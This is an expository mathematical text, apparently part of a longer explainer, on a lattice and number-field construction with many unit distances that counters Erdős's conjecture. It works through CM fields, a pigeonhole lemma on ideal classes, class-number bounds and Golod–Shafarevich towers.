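For Z[ζ₁₂] with R = 2, the window contains 73 points, which are exactly the sums of two twelfth roots of unity. The angle between the two roots determines the absolute values of a point's coordinates and how many neighbours it has in the window.

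| Angle between the roots | Absolute values of the two coordinates | Points | Neighbours of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2, 2 | 12 | 3 |
| 30° | 1.93, 0.52 | 12 | 6 |
| 60° | 1.73, 1.73 | 12 | 4 |
| 90° | 1.41, 1.41 | 12 | 6 |
| 120° | 1, 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 150° | 0.52, 1.93 | 12 | 6 |
| 180° | 0, 0 | 1 | 12 |

The smaller window B₁ contains the 13 points in the rows for 120° and 180°, and each of them has all 12 neighbours, so there are at least ½·12·13 = 78 unit distances. The last column adds up to 456 over all 73 points, which counts each unit distance twice, so the true number is 228. Some neighbours of a point near the edge of the window fall outside it. A point can be near the edge because of its second coordinate even when its projection is close to the centre of the disc, as with the 12 points in the row for 150°.

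### Counting the points from below

To use the inequality for 2ν(P) when f is large, we need a lower bound on the number of lattice points in B_(R−1). Its volume is (π(R−1)²)^f, so we expect the number of points to be about this volume divided by the covolume of the lattice. In the plane, this estimate is good as R tends to infinity, because only a small fraction of the points in a large disc are near its edge. Here R stays fixed while f grows, and most of the volume is near the boundary. With R = 10 and f = 100, B_(R−1) has only 0.9^200, or about 7·10^(−10), of the volume of B_R. A window of fixed size may also contain far fewer points than the estimate predicts.

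Alon and colleagues avoid the second problem by shifting the lattice. A shifted copy Λ + s has the same differences between points as Λ, so the earlier statements about neighbours and the projection still hold. We can therefore choose the shift that gives the most points.

The average over all shifts is easy to calculate. We cut a region of volume V along the cells of the lattice and slide every piece back into one cell, moving it by a lattice vector. The pieces cover the cell in overlapping layers, and the average number of layers is V/covolume. But the number of layers above a point s is exactly the number of points of Λ + s in the region. So the average number of points is V/covolume, and at least one shift does as well as the average. For that shift, B_(R−1) contains at least

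(π(R−1)²)^f / covolume

points. From now on P is the projection of the points of this shifted lattice that lie in B_R.

If R is at least 2, then R − 1 is at least R/2, and we can replace (R−1)² by R²/4. Now write |U| = a^f, so that a is the size of U per coordinate. The bound becomes

2ν(P) ≥ (a·πR² / (4·covolume^(1/f)))^f.

### Counting the points from above

Having many unit distances is useful only if P isn't too large. The upper bound on |P| uses the separation δ, a number between 0 and 1 such that every non-zero lattice vector has some coordinate of absolute value at least δ. For the Minkowski lattice of a ring of integers, we can take δ = 1, because the f absolute values of a non-zero element can't all be less than 1.

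Around each point of the window we place a product of f open discs of radius δ/2, one disc in each coordinate. Two of these products can't overlap, since their centres differ by at least δ in some coordinate. They all fit into the window B_(R+δ/2), which is contained in B_(3R/2). Comparing volumes gives

|P|·(πδ²/4)^f ≤ (π·9R²/4)^f, and hence |P| ≤ (9R²/δ²)^f.

Both bounds are crude. For Z[ζ₁₂] with R = 2, the upper bound on |P| is 36² = 1,296, while the unshifted window has 73 points. The lower bound on 2ν(P) is about 39.5, while the true value is 456. This doesn't matter for the theorem as long as the error per coordinate stays bounded and a is large enough to make up for it.

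### The condition on a and v

To compare the two counts, let v be an upper bound for δ^(−2)·covolume^(1/f). Alon and colleagues describe v as a bound on the skewness of the lattice. It is large when the lattice has a lot of volume per point even though some of its points are close together. Replacing covolume^(1/f) by vδ² in the lower bound gives

2ν(P) ≥ (aπR² / (4vδ²))^f, while |P| ≤ (9R²/δ²)^f.

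Both sides contain the factor R²/δ². The first expression is larger than the second exactly when aπ/(4v) > 9, which means

a > 36v/π ≈ 11.5·v.

The products of discs with radius δ/2 around the lattice points don't overlap, so the covolume is at least (πδ²/4)^f, and v is at least π/4. The condition therefore always requires a > 9, or more than 9^f vectors in U. The condition does not depend on δ. This is essential because the method that makes U large also makes δ very small, and a could never grow as fast as 1/δ.

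Suppose now that we have lattices with f tending to infinity and with the same a, v and δ, and that a > 36v/π. We also fix R. Write M for 9R²/δ² and N for aπR²/(4vδ²), so that N > M > 1. Then |P| ≤ M^f and 2ν(P) ≥ N^f. Taking logarithms, we get

log(2ν(P)) / log|P| ≥ (f·log N)/(f·log M) = 1 + log(aπ/(36v)) / log(9R²/δ²).

The degree f cancels, and the last term is a fixed positive number. If P has fewer than M^f points, the ratio on the left is larger. The sets grow without limit, since 2ν(P) ≤ |P|² implies that |P| is at least N^(f/2). The factor 2 in front of ν(P) becomes negligible as f grows, so any exponent gain ε slightly below the last term works once f is large enough.

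For example, take the made-up values v = 2, δ = 1/1000 and R = 2, and let a be twice the threshold, about 45.8. Then M is 3.6·10⁷ and N is 2M. At f = 10, the set has at most about 4·10⁷⁵ points, and 2ν(P) is at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times that bound. At f = 100, the bound is about 10⁷⁵⁶ and the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3·10³⁰. In both cases the factor is the bound raised to the power 0.0398.

With δ equal to one millionth instead, the power drops to 0.0222. Enlarging the window to R = 20 with the original δ also lowers it, to 0.0315. With these estimates the best choice is R = 2, the smallest value the lemma allows. A smaller δ lowers ε, but ε stays positive as long as δ is the same for every f. If δ shrank as f grew, the exponent could still fall back to 1.

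### Comparing averages instead

The factor 36/π is a result of the way Alon and colleagues count, and a different comparison almost removes the condition. OpenAI had earlier calculated the average number of points and the average number of unit distances over the same random shift. For a given u in U, both x and x + u lie in B_R when each coordinate of x lies in the overlap of two discs of radius R whose centres are 1 apart. If q is the overlap as a fraction of one disc, the two averages are

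(πR²)^f / covolume for the points, and |U|·(qπR²)^f / covolume for the ordered pairs.

The covolume cancels when we divide the average number of pairs by the average number of points, leaving |U|·q^f. Some shift that puts points in the window must have at least this ratio of pairs to points, since otherwise the ratio of the averages would be smaller. For that shift, the points have on average at least (aq)^f neighbours at distance 1.

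The condition a > 1/q is now enough. The fraction q is about 0.685 for R = 2, 0.936 for R = 10 and 0.994 for R = 100, so any a above 1 works if R is large enough. We still need the packing bound on |P| to turn growth in f into a power of |P|, and that bound gets weaker as R grows. Sawin also compares the number of pairs directly with the number of points, in a form that gives larger exponents.

The version with 36v/π is shorter and keeps all the estimates separate. It requires a much larger a, but Alon and colleagues produce U in a way that lets them make a as large as they like.

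In *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances*, Lee, Pohoata and Zhu (2026) use the same two counts but work only with real numbers. They take a totally real field of degree d with discriminant Δ and keep the elements of its ring of integers whose values under all d embeddings lie between −X and X. There are at least X^d/√Δ of these and at most (1 + 2X)^d. The upper bound again comes from a packing argument, with cubes in place of discs.

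By averaging, some cube of side X contains at least X^d/√Δ lattice points. Subtracting one of them from all of them moves their coordinates into the range from −X to X, so the final lower bound needs no shift. Any one of the embeddings then sends pairs (x, y) of these elements to points in the plane. Since an embedding is injective, two pairs of points have equal squared distances in the plane exactly when they do in the field. Lee and colleagues use this to find, for some fixed ε > 0 and every n, an n-point set in which every subset A of at least two points has a distance that occurs at least on the order of |A|²/n^(1−ε) times. Taking A to be the whole set gives another counterexample to Erdős's conjecture.

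### Why one ring of integers gives only linear growth

For Z[ζ₁₂], δ is 1 and v is √3, so the companion paper's condition requires a to exceed 19.8. Since f = 2, U would need at least 394 vectors, but it has only 12.

Enlarging the window can't give any point more than 12 neighbours, so n points taken from this lattice have at most 6n unit distances. With R = 10, an average shift puts about 33,000 lattice points in the window, and by OpenAI's comparison some shift gives an average of at least 10.5 neighbours per point. The subset-sum construction does better for 33,000 points, with about 15 neighbours per point. In any fixed lattice of this kind, a point has at most |U| neighbours, so the number of unit distances grows only linearly in n as R increases.

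Letting the degree grow is not enough either if we use only rings of integers. By Kronecker's theorem, U then contains only roots of unity, and the number of these in a field of degree 2f grows only slightly faster than f. So a tends to 1, and no fixed R satisfies even the weaker condition a > 1/q.

To get more vectors of absolute value 1, we must allow denominators, as with (3 + 4i)/5 in Q(i). We fix an ordinary positive integer D and replace the ring by the lattice of all x/D with x in the ring. This changes the separation δ from 1 to 1/D and divides the covolume by D^(2f). These changes cancel in δ^(−2)·covolume^(1/f), leaving ½·|discriminant|^(1/(2f)), which is half the root discriminant. So whatever D we choose, v stays bounded along a sequence of fields if the root discriminant does. Dividing by D lowers the exponent gain because it makes δ smaller, but it does not change the number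 that a must exceed.

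## Making many numbers of absolute value one

Kronecker's theorem says that if an element of a ring of integers has absolute value 1 under every embedding, it is a root of unity. To prove this, let u be such an element. Its powers u², u³, … are also in the ring and have absolute value 1 under every embedding, so they all lie in the window B₁. Since B₁ contains only finitely many lattice points, two of these powers are equal, and dividing one by the other shows that some positive power of u is 1.

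The proof fails for (3 + 4i)/5 because its higher powers, starting with (−7 + 24i)/25 and (−117 + 44i)/125, need larger and larger denominators, so no single lattice contains all of them. OpenAI's model first considered the units of a CM field K, since units have no denominators. K has infinitely many units when its degree is above 2, but only finitely many units u satisfy u·ū = 1, and these are again roots of unity. This is because K and its real subfield L have unit groups of the same rank, as noted in OpenAI's record of the reasoning.

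So the numbers in U need a common denominator D that does not grow with the degree of the field. We want at least a^f of these numbers in a field of degree 2f, with a as large as we like.

### Why the field has to be a CM field

In a CM field, as we saw with the projection, an element with absolute value 1 under one embedding has absolute value 1 under all of them. In other fields this can fail. The polynomial x⁴ − x³ − x² − x + 1 has two roots on the unit circle, about −0.651 ± 0.759i, and two real roots, about 1.722 and 0.581. If u is one of the roots on the circle, its powers are infinitely many different points of the unit circle, all in a ring of integers of degree 4. But another embedding sends u^N to about 1.722^N, so a window with room for shifts by the first N powers must be about that large. OpenAI's record shows that, in general, for a fixed degree, this limits n points to on the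 order of log n usable directions, which is no better than the subset-sum construction.

This is also why Alon and colleagues remark that their lemma, which they state for any field that complex conjugation maps to itself, is useful only for CM fields. In a totally real field every prime ideal equals its conjugate, so the lemma has no prime ideals to apply to. In the remaining fields the units alone give infinitely many numbers of absolute value 1 in the plane, but with no control over their size under the other embeddings.

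Conversely, any number other than 1 and −1 that meets the condition under every embedding generates a CM field. Let u be such a number. Under each embedding 1/u is the complex conjugate of u, so s = u + 1/u is real and lies strictly between −2 and 2. So Q(s) is totally real, and s² − 4 is negative under every embedding. Since u is a root of x² − sx + 1, adjoining the square root of s² − 4 to Q(s) gives Q(u), which is therefore a CM field. Akhtari, Vaaler and Widmer (2025), in *Effective equidistribution of norm one elements in CM-fields*, credit this characterisation to Blanksby and Loxton and deduce that all such numbers in a given field together generate a CM field, unless 1 and −1 are the only ones. If the given field is larger than this CM field, its degree is higher but U is the same.

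In a CM field K, the numbers with absolute value 1 under every embedding are exactly the quotients β/β̄ with β non-zero. Conversely, if u·ū = 1 and u ≠ −1, then u = β/β̄ with β = 1 + u, because 1 + ū = 1 + 1/u = (1 + u)/u. For u = −1, we can take β to be the square root that generates K over L. This is a special case of Hilbert's Theorem 90.

A single CM field therefore contains many numbers of absolute value 1, but most of them have different denominators. For Q(i), the asymptotic formula of Akhtari and colleagues gives about (4/π)·C such numbers with denominator at most C in lowest terms. For C = 100, the formula gives 127. The true number is 132, made up of the four units plus eight points for each of the 16 primitive Pythagorean triples with hypotenuse below 100. The smallest common denominator of these 132 numbers is about 5·10¹⁷.

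A better way to get many numbers with a small common denominator is to use few primes and a larger field. The field Q(i, √3) had only 12 vectors in U when we used its ring of integers as the lattice, while the companion paper's condition required at least 394. Now we allow powers of 13 as denominators. The prime 13 splits completely in this field, and one of its factors is 2 + ζ₁₂. Dividing this factor by its conjugate gives

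(21 + 2√3 + (14 − 3√3)i)/26.

Replacing √3 by −√3 gives a second number, which comes from the other conjugate pair of factors. Both numbers have absolute value 1 under every embedding, and D = 13 is enough for both because the ring contains some elements with half-integer coefficients. We can raise each number to any power from −m to m and multiply by any of the 12 roots of unity, and 13^m still clears the denominator. This gives 12·(2m + 1)² numbers, which is 108 for m = 1, 300 for m = 2 and 588 for m = 3, enough to meet the condition. Q(i) gives only 28 with the same denominator, 13³. The factor 2m + 1 occurs once for every conjugate pair of ideals above 13, so its exponent grows with the degree of the field as long as 13 splits completely.

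### The pigeonhole lemma

The calculation for Q(i, √3) relied on every ideal being principal. In fields of large degree we should expect a nontrivial class group, so a prime ideal P above p need not have a generator. The power P^h(K) is always principal, but using its generator would put a power of p as large as p^h(K) in the denominator, and h(K) can grow exponentially with f. Alon and colleagues instead compare many ideals with each other, so it doesn't matter which class they belong to.

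Let K be a CM field, and let P₁, …, P_s be prime ideals of its ring of integers such that these and their conjugates are 2s different ideals. Choose positive integers k₁, …, k_s. For all exponents a_j between 0 and k_j, form the ideal

I = P₁^(a₁)·P̄₁^(k₁−a₁) ⋯ P_s^(a_s)·P̄_s^(k_s−a_s).

There are (k₁ + 1)⋯(k_s + 1) choices of exponents, and by unique factorisation they all give different ideals. Multiplying any of these ideals by its conjugate gives the same product, in which P_j and P̄_j both have exponent k_j.

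These ideals fall into at most h(K) classes, so by the pigeonhole principle some class contains at least (k₁ + 1)⋯(k_s + 1)/h(K) of them. We fix one ideal J in that class. Every ideal I in the class then equals αJ for some α in K.

The number α need not have absolute value 1. Since I·Ī = J·J̄, the number α·ᾱ generates the ideal (1), so it is a unit, but possibly not 1. We chose α only up to multiplication by a unit of K, and a unit can be large under one embedding and small under another. In Q(i, √3), for example, 1 + ζ₁₂ is a unit whose two absolute values are about 1.93 and 0.52.

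To fix this, we set u = α/ᾱ, which has absolute value 1 under every embedding, whichever α we chose. Multiplying α by a unit η multiplies u by η/η̄. This factor is an algebraic integer with absolute value 1 under every embedding, so it is a root of unity by Kronecker's theorem.

Different ideals I give different numbers u. As α·ᾱ is a unit, 1/ᾱ generates the same ideal as α, so u generates the same ideal as α². In the factorisation of that ideal, P_j has exponent 2(a_j − b_j), where b_j is its exponent in J, and P̄_j has the opposite exponent. We can therefore recover every a_j from u, and

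|U| ≥ (k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1)⋯(k_s + 1) / h(K).

The denominators are bounded because none of these exponents is below −2k_j. If P_j lies above an ordinary prime p that doesn't ramify, multiplying by p^(2k_j) removes every negative power of P_j and P̄_j. If several ideals lie above the same p, we only need the largest of the exponents 2k_j. If they lie above different ordinary primes, we multiply the corresponding powers of those primes. If we use every ideal above a single prime p with the same k, then D = p^(2k), regardless of the number of ideals.

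When K = L(i), each u gives a way to write 4D² as a sum of two squares in L. The numbers x = D(u + ū) and y = D(u − ū)/i lie in L's ring of integers and satisfy x + iy = 2Du, so x² + y² = 4D². Alon and colleagues showed that the number of such representations is nearly bounded in a fixed field.

Taking α/ᾱ doubles the exponents, which makes D larger than necessary. Sawin avoids this by sorting the ideals into finer classes, so that all the numbers β from one class have the same β·β̄, and by using an ideal as the lattice instead of the ring. For a single completely split prime, his separation is p^(−k/2), compared with p^(−2k) here. This affects the size of the gain in the exponent, which is positive either way.

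### Class numbers 1, 2 and 3

In Q(i), the prime 5 gives the ideals P = (2 + i) and P̄ = (2 − i). With k = 1 there are two ideals to compare, and they share a class because h = 1. Taking J = P̄ and I = P, we get α = (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5. This already has absolute value 1, because in an imaginary quadratic field α·ᾱ is a positive unit of the ordinary integers, which can only be 1. The lemma doesn't use this fact and still takes u = α/ᾱ = α² = (−7 + 24i)/25, or (−7 − 24i)/25 if we exchange I and J. It also counts u = 1, which comes from I = J.

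The lemma thus guarantees only two of the 20 numbers with denominator 25. For general k, it guarantees k + 1 of the 4(4k + 1) numbers with denominator 5^(2k). Its count leaves out the odd powers of (3 + 4i)/5 and about half of the even ones. It also includes each remaining power only once, although multiplying by the four units gives four different numbers. As k grows, the ratio of the actual count to the guaranteed one approaches 16, which is harmless as long as k can be large.

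In Q(√−5), where h = 2, the prime 3 is the product of the ideals B and B′, neither of which is principal. With k = 1 the pigeonhole principle promises nothing, since two ideals could lie in two different classes. In fact B and B′ are both in the class of non-principal ideals, so their ratio is principal. To find it, note that B′/B = B′²/(3), because B·B′ = (3). The ideal B′² has norm 9 and generator 2 + √−5, so

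α = (2 + √−5)/3.

The number (2 + √−5)/3 has squared absolute value (4 + 5)/9 = 1, and the recipe turns it into u = (−1 + 4√−5)/9. So 3 is the denominator of a number of absolute value 1, even though it is not a norm from ℤ[√−5].

The smallest class number for which the ideals fall into more than one class is 3, as in Q(√−23). The prime 2 splits there into P and P̄, which lie in different classes. The table lists the ideals for each k, grouped by class.

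| k | Ideals, with those in the same class joined by "and" | Numbers u guaranteed | Numbers u obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P; P̄ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | P²; PP̄; P̄² | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | P³ and P̄³; P²P̄; PP̄² | 2 | 2 |

For k ≤ 2, the lemma gives only the trivial u = 1. At k = 3 there are four ideals and only three classes, so two of the ideals must be in the same class. These are P³ and P̄³, which are principal, with generators (3 ± √−23)/2 of norm 8. The ratio of the generators is α = (−7 + 3√−23)/16, which has absolute value one because 49 + 9·23 = 256 = 16².

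### The number of ideals against the class number

Suppose now that an ordinary prime p splits completely in a CM field K of degree 2f. It gives f conjugate pairs of prime ideals. Using all of them with the same exponent k, we get

|U| ≥ (k + 1)^f / h(K), with D = p^(2k).

The numerator grows exponentially in f, so the outcome depends on how fast h(K) grows. Alon and colleagues cite Borel and Prasad for the bound h(K) ≤ |Disc K|, which holds for fields of degree at least 4. They note that several standard arguments give similar bounds. OpenAI deduced a slightly weaker bound from Minkowski's theorem on ideal classes by counting ideals of small norm. For CM fields, the same method also gives the stronger bound in a few lines.

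Write n = 2f for the degree. By Minkowski's theorem, every ideal class of a field without real embeddings contains an ideal of norm at most

X = (n!/n^n)·(4/π)^(n/2)·√|Disc K|.

So h(K) is at most the number of ideals of norm up to X. To bound that number, we add up 1/N(I)² over all non-zero ideals I. Each ideal of norm at most X contributes at least 1/X², so there are at most X² times the sum of them. The sum itself is at most (π²/6)^n. This is because an ordinary prime p has at most n prime ideals above it, each of norm at least p, so the sum is no larger than the n-th power of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Putting the two together gives

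h(K) ≤ (n!/n^n)²·(2π/3)^n·|Disc K|.

For n = 4, the factor in front of |Disc K| is about 0.17, and it decreases as n grows, so h(K) ≤ |Disc K|.

If the root discriminant is at most ρ, then |Disc K| is at most ρ^(2f), and we obtain

|U| ≥ ((k + 1)/ρ²)^f.

The number a from the lattice argument is therefore at least (k + 1)/ρ², a bound that does not depend on f. For example, if ρ = 100, there are at most 10,000^f classes. Taking k = 9,999 then guarantees only one number, while k = 99,999 guarantees at least 10^f. Since ρ and p are the same for the whole family of fields, we can choose one k large enough to satisfy the condition on a and keep it fixed as f tends to infinity.

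Multiplying a by 10 means multiplying k by about 10, which raises D = p^(2k) to roughly the tenth power. The exponent gain has log(1/δ) = 2k·log p in its denominator, so a large k makes it very small, though still positive. The model's original proof instead used t completely split primes, each with exponent 1, which give 2^(tf) ideals. Ten times as many choices per conjugate pair then require only three or four more primes, rather than a k ten times larger, but the extra splitting conditions make the fields harder to find.

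In a single field, where f is fixed and k grows, the same lemma only shows that |U| is at least a constant times k^f, which is a power of log D. If f grows instead, k can stay fixed only while the root discriminant ρ stays bounded, because a larger ρ would require a larger k and therefore a larger D. The proof therefore takes its fields from a Golod–Shafarevich tower.

### Earlier work on torsion in class groups

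Number theorists had already combined split primes with the pigeonhole principle for a different purpose. The ℓ-torsion of a class group consists of the classes whose ℓ-th power is the class of principal ideals. Its size is at most the class number, and a much better bound is hard to prove. Ellenberg and Venkatesh's *Reflection principles and bounds for class group torsion* (2007) proves one using prime ideals of small norm. Harrison's *Ellenberg–Venkatesh notes* gives the argument for imaginary quadratic fields, where it is short.

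Let d be a positive integer for which the ring of integers of Q(√−d) consists of the numbers x + y√−d with x and y ordinary integers. The norm of x + y√−d is x² + dy², so any element of norm below d has y = 0 and is an ordinary integer. Now let p₁, …, p_M be different primes below d^(1/(2ℓ)) that split, and pick an ideal P_i above each. Suppose the classes of P_i and P_j, with i ≠ j, differ by an ℓ-torsion class. Then P_i^ℓ and P_j^ℓ are in the same class, so P_i^ℓ·P̄_j^ℓ is principal. Its norm is p_i^ℓ·p_j^ℓ, which is less than d, so its generator is an ordinary integer and the ideal equals its own conjugate. This is a contradiction, because the conjugate is P̄_i^ℓ·P_j^ℓ, a different ideal. So no two of the M ideal classes differ by an ℓ-torsion class, and the ℓ-torsion has at most h/M elements.

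The class number is at most about d^(1/2), and under the generalised Riemann hypothesis there are enough small split primes to lower the exponent for the ℓ-torsion to about 1/2 − 1/(2ℓ). For ℓ = 3 this exponent is 1/3, which Ellenberg and Venkatesh reached without the hypothesis. They used the fact that all but finitely many primes congruent to 2 mod 3 split in Q(√−d) or in Q(√(3d)), and that the 3-torsion of the two fields has about the same size. Pierce had earlier obtained an exponent of 0.4643 for ℓ = 3, and Helfgott and Venkatesh had obtained 0.4417. In *A new pointwise bound for 3-torsion of class groups* (2025), Chan and Koymans allowed larger split primes, so they had to bound the relations between those primes.

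Ellenberg and Venkatesh got the idea of using small split primes from Kannan Soundararajan and, independently, from Philippe Michel. They note that Boyd and Kisilevsky, and Madan and Madden, had used it earlier. Alon and colleagues credit this line of work for the pigeonhole step, as does Sawin, but OpenAI's paper doesn't cite it.

The two arguments use ideals in the same class in opposite ways. For Ellenberg and Venkatesh, two such ideals would produce an element too small to exist, so the ideals must lie in different classes and the class group must be large enough to contain those classes. In the unit distance construction, the discriminant limits the number of classes, so some ideals must share a class, and each coincidence yields a unit vector. A bound on torsion needs only one impossible element, but it depends on the exact size of the norms, since the argument stops working when they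 reach d. The 2026 proof needs exponentially many elements but works with any denominator that doesn't grow with the degree. The constants in Ellenberg and Venkatesh's general bounds depend on the degree of the field in an unspecified way, so those bounds cannot replace h(K) ≤ |Disc K| when the degree tends to infinity.

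## Towers of number fields with bounded root discriminant

The proof needs a sequence of CM fields K = L(i) whose degrees tend to infinity, whose root discriminants stay below a constant ρ, and in which at least one fixed prime p splits completely. The hard part is keeping the root discriminant bounded while the degree grows. Once we can do that, making a prime split takes little extra work.

### Why familiar fields fail

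Cyclotomic fields (apart from Q itself) are CM fields and can have arbitrarily large degree, but their root discriminants are unbounded. The field generated over Q by a primitive w-th root of unity has root discriminant w divided by the product of p^(1/(p−1)) over the primes p dividing w. For w = 12 this is 12/(2·√3), or about 3.46. For w = 101 it is about 96.4, and for w = 1,024 it is 512. Sawin notes that it is always at least √(w/2), so it tends to infinity with the degree.

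Adjoining many square roots doesn't keep the root discriminant bounded either. Each new √q, for a prime q ≡ 1 (mod 4), doubles the degree but multiplies the root discriminant by √q. Such fields still give more unit distances than Erdős's grid, though not by a factor of n^δ for any fixed δ > 0.

Both families are abelian, meaning that their Galois groups are commutative, and no abelian family of growing degree has bounded root discriminant. By the conductor–discriminant formula, the discriminant of an abelian field of degree n is, up to sign, the product of the conductors of n different Dirichlet characters. These characters are certain periodic functions on the integers, and the conductor is essentially the period. There are at most m characters of conductor m, so for any C, at most C² characters have conductor up to C. If n is at least 2C², at least half of the n conductors therefore exceed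 C, and the root discriminant is at least √C.

### Class field towers

Ramification makes the root discriminant grow. If no prime ideal of L ramifies in an extension M, then M and L have the same root discriminant. For example, adjoining i to Q(√−5), which has discriminant −20, gives Q(i, √5), which has degree 4 and discriminant 400. Both fields have root discriminant √20, or about 4.47, because the primes 2 and 5 already ramify in Q(√−5) and no prime ideal of Q(√−5) ramifies in Q(i, √5).

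So it would be enough to find infinitely many unramified extensions of a single field. By class field theory, every number field K has a largest abelian extension that is unramified everywhere (which also means that no real embedding becomes complex), called its Hilbert class field. Its degree over K is the class number h(K). For example, Q(√−5) has class number 2, and its Hilbert class field is Q(i, √5).

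*Infinite class field towers* (Hoelscher, 2008) describes how to repeat this step to build the class field tower of K, in which K₀ = K and each K_(i+1) is the Hilbert class field of K_i. The tower stops when it reaches a field of class number 1, because then there is no further unramified abelian extension. For Q(√−5) it stops after one step, at Q(i, √5). By Minkowski's theorem, every ideal class of Q(i, √5) contains an ideal of norm at most 3, and the field has no ideals of norm 2 or 3, so its class number is 1.

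Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that some of these towers never stop, which had been an open question. One is the tower of Q(√−30030), where 30030 = 2·3·5·7·11·13. Every field in it has root discriminant √120120, or about 346.6, however large its degree. A base field with many ramified primes is convenient for getting an infinite tower, but it isn't necessary. Hoelscher cites René Schoof's example Q(√−3321607), which has an infinite tower although 3321607 is the only prime that ramifies in the base field.

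These towers have growing degree and bounded root discriminant, but their fields are usually not CM fields. The Hilbert class field of Q(√−23), for instance, contains a root of x³ − x − 1, which generates a cubic field with one real embedding and two complex ones. Every subfield of a CM field is either totally real or CM, so this Hilbert class field is not CM. The 2026 proof therefore uses a tower of totally real fields L and adjoins i to each.

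### A tower over the rationals

Alon and colleagues start from Q, which has no unramified extensions, so they must let some primes ramify. They fix a finite set T of odd primes and consider all totally real Galois extensions L of Q whose degree is a power of 2 and in which only primes in T ramify. The smallest field containing two such extensions also has these properties.

The root discriminants of all these fields have a common bound. Suppose p has ramification index e in L, meaning that every prime ideal above p occurs e times in the factorisation of p. The index e is a power of 2 and p is odd, so p doesn't divide e, which means the ramification is tame. The prime p then contributes a factor of p^(1−1/e), which is less than p, to the root discriminant. The root discriminant of L is therefore less than the product of the primes in T.

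When p divides e, the contribution of p has no bound of this kind, so T must not contain 2. For example, the cyclotomic field of 2^m-th roots of unity has degree 2^(m−1), and only 2 ramifies in it, but its root discriminant is also 2^(m−1).

The remaining question is whether the degrees of the fields L are bounded. Let G be the Galois group of the smallest field that contains all of them, which is the group of that field's symmetries that preserve addition and multiplication. G is a pro-2 group, which means that it is determined by its finite quotients and that their orders are powers of 2. Each finite quotient is the Galois group of one of the fields L, and its order is the degree of that field. The degrees are therefore unbounded exactly when G is infinite.

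We can describe G by generators and relations without knowing its size. Let d be the smallest number of elements that generate G, meaning that their images generate every finite quotient of G, and let r be the smallest number of relations between these generators needed to determine G. For example, the group of order 4 in which every element squares to 1 has d = 2, with generators x and y, and r = 3, with relations x² = 1, y² = 1 and xy = yx.

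For the published example, take T = {3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17}. The number d depends only on the largest quotient of G in which every element squares to 1. This quotient belongs to the largest field L_T that we can obtain by adjoining square roots. We may adjoin √m when m is a product of different primes in T and leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, since otherwise 2 would ramify. The primes 3, 7 and 11 leave remainder 3, so m must contain an even number of them. This leaves half of the 2⁶ products, and

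L_T = Q(√5, √13, √17, √21, √33),

which has degree 2⁵ = 32. Hence d = 5.

The bound on r goes back to Shafarevich. *Cutting towers of number fields* (Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, 2019) gives it in a form that can be evaluated by hand. Ramification at each prime p in T is tame, so a single element τ generates it, and p contributes one relation, στσ⁻¹ = τ^p, where σ is another element. A reciprocity law makes one of these relations redundant. A correction term counts the rational numbers, up to squares, in which every prime appears to an even power and which are squares modulo each prime in T. The only candidate other than 1 is −1, which isn't a square modulo 3, so the correction is zero and r ≤ 6 − 1 = 5.

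### Why too few relations cannot make a group finite

The Golod–Shafarevich theorem, in the sharpened form that Sawin credits to Gaschütz and Vinberg, gives r > d²/4 for every non-trivial finite group of 2-power order. So a non-trivial pro-2 group with finitely many generators and r ≤ d²/4 is infinite. The same holds for any prime in place of 2. For our G, d²/4 is 6.25 and r is at most 5, so G is infinite.

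*Kazhdan quotients of Golod-Shafarevich groups*, a 2009 paper, points out that the underlying inequality is a statement about algebras. The group algebra of a finite group consists of sums of group elements with coefficients 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Its dimension is the order of the group, so if the corresponding algebra for G has infinite dimension, G must be infinite.

For each generator x, let u = x − 1. The algebra consists of sums of words in d letters u₁, …, u_d, which need not commute. Without relations there would be dⁿ words of length n. Each relation in the group becomes an equation between words. For example, x² = 1 becomes u² = 0, and xy = yx becomes uv = vu. No equation contains a single letter as a term, because otherwise we could do without one of the generators.

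Suppose for simplicity that the equations involve only words of length 2, and let aₙ be the number of linearly independent words of length n that remain. We get words of length n by adding a letter to words of length n − 1, which gives d·aₙ₋₁ possibilities. The new equations between them come from putting a relation after a word of length n − 2, so there are at most r·aₙ₋₂ of them. Hence

aₙ ≥ d·aₙ₋₁ − r·aₙ₋₂.

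We start with a₀ = 1 and a₁ = d. For d = 5 and r = 6, the lower bounds are 1, 5, 19, 65, 211 and so on, with general term 3^(n+1) − 2^(n+1), so the algebra is infinite-dimensional. For d = 5 and r = 7, they are 1, 5, 18, 55, 149, 360, 757, 1,265, 1,026 and then −3,725, so the inequality doesn't rule out a finite-dimensional algebra.

The threshold d²/4 comes from the ratio of successive terms. If r ≤ d²/4 and aₙ₋₁ is at least d/2 times aₙ₋₂, then dividing the inequality by aₙ₋₁ gives

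aₙ/aₙ₋₁ ≥ d − (d²/4)/(d/2) = d/2.

The first ratio is d, so no later ratio falls below d/2, and aₙ is never zero.

In an actual group the equations can also contain longer words, and the inequality then no longer holds term by term. The survey *Golod-Shafarevich groups* (2012) works instead with the series H(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …. For a finite group, the inequality becomes

H(t)·(1 − dt + rt²) ≥ 1 for 0 < t < 1.

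If the group is finite, the polynomial 1 − dt + rt² must be positive for every t between 0 and 1, because H(t) is positive. So if the polynomial is zero or negative anywhere in that range, the group is infinite. For d = 5 and r = 6, the polynomial is (1 − 2t)(1 − 3t), which is negative between 1/3 and 1/2.

The theorem doesn't determine whether a group with more relations is finite or infinite. For example, two generators with the relations x² = 1 and y² = 1 give an infinite group with d = r = 2, but the quaternion group of order 8 has the same d and r. For the tower of Q(√−30030), d is 5 and r is at most 6, just under d²/4 = 6.25, so the theorem applies.

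### Making a prime split

An infinite G gives totally real fields of unbounded degree and bounded root discriminant, but there may be no prime that splits completely in all of them. We use a prime's Frobenius element to force that prime to split completely.

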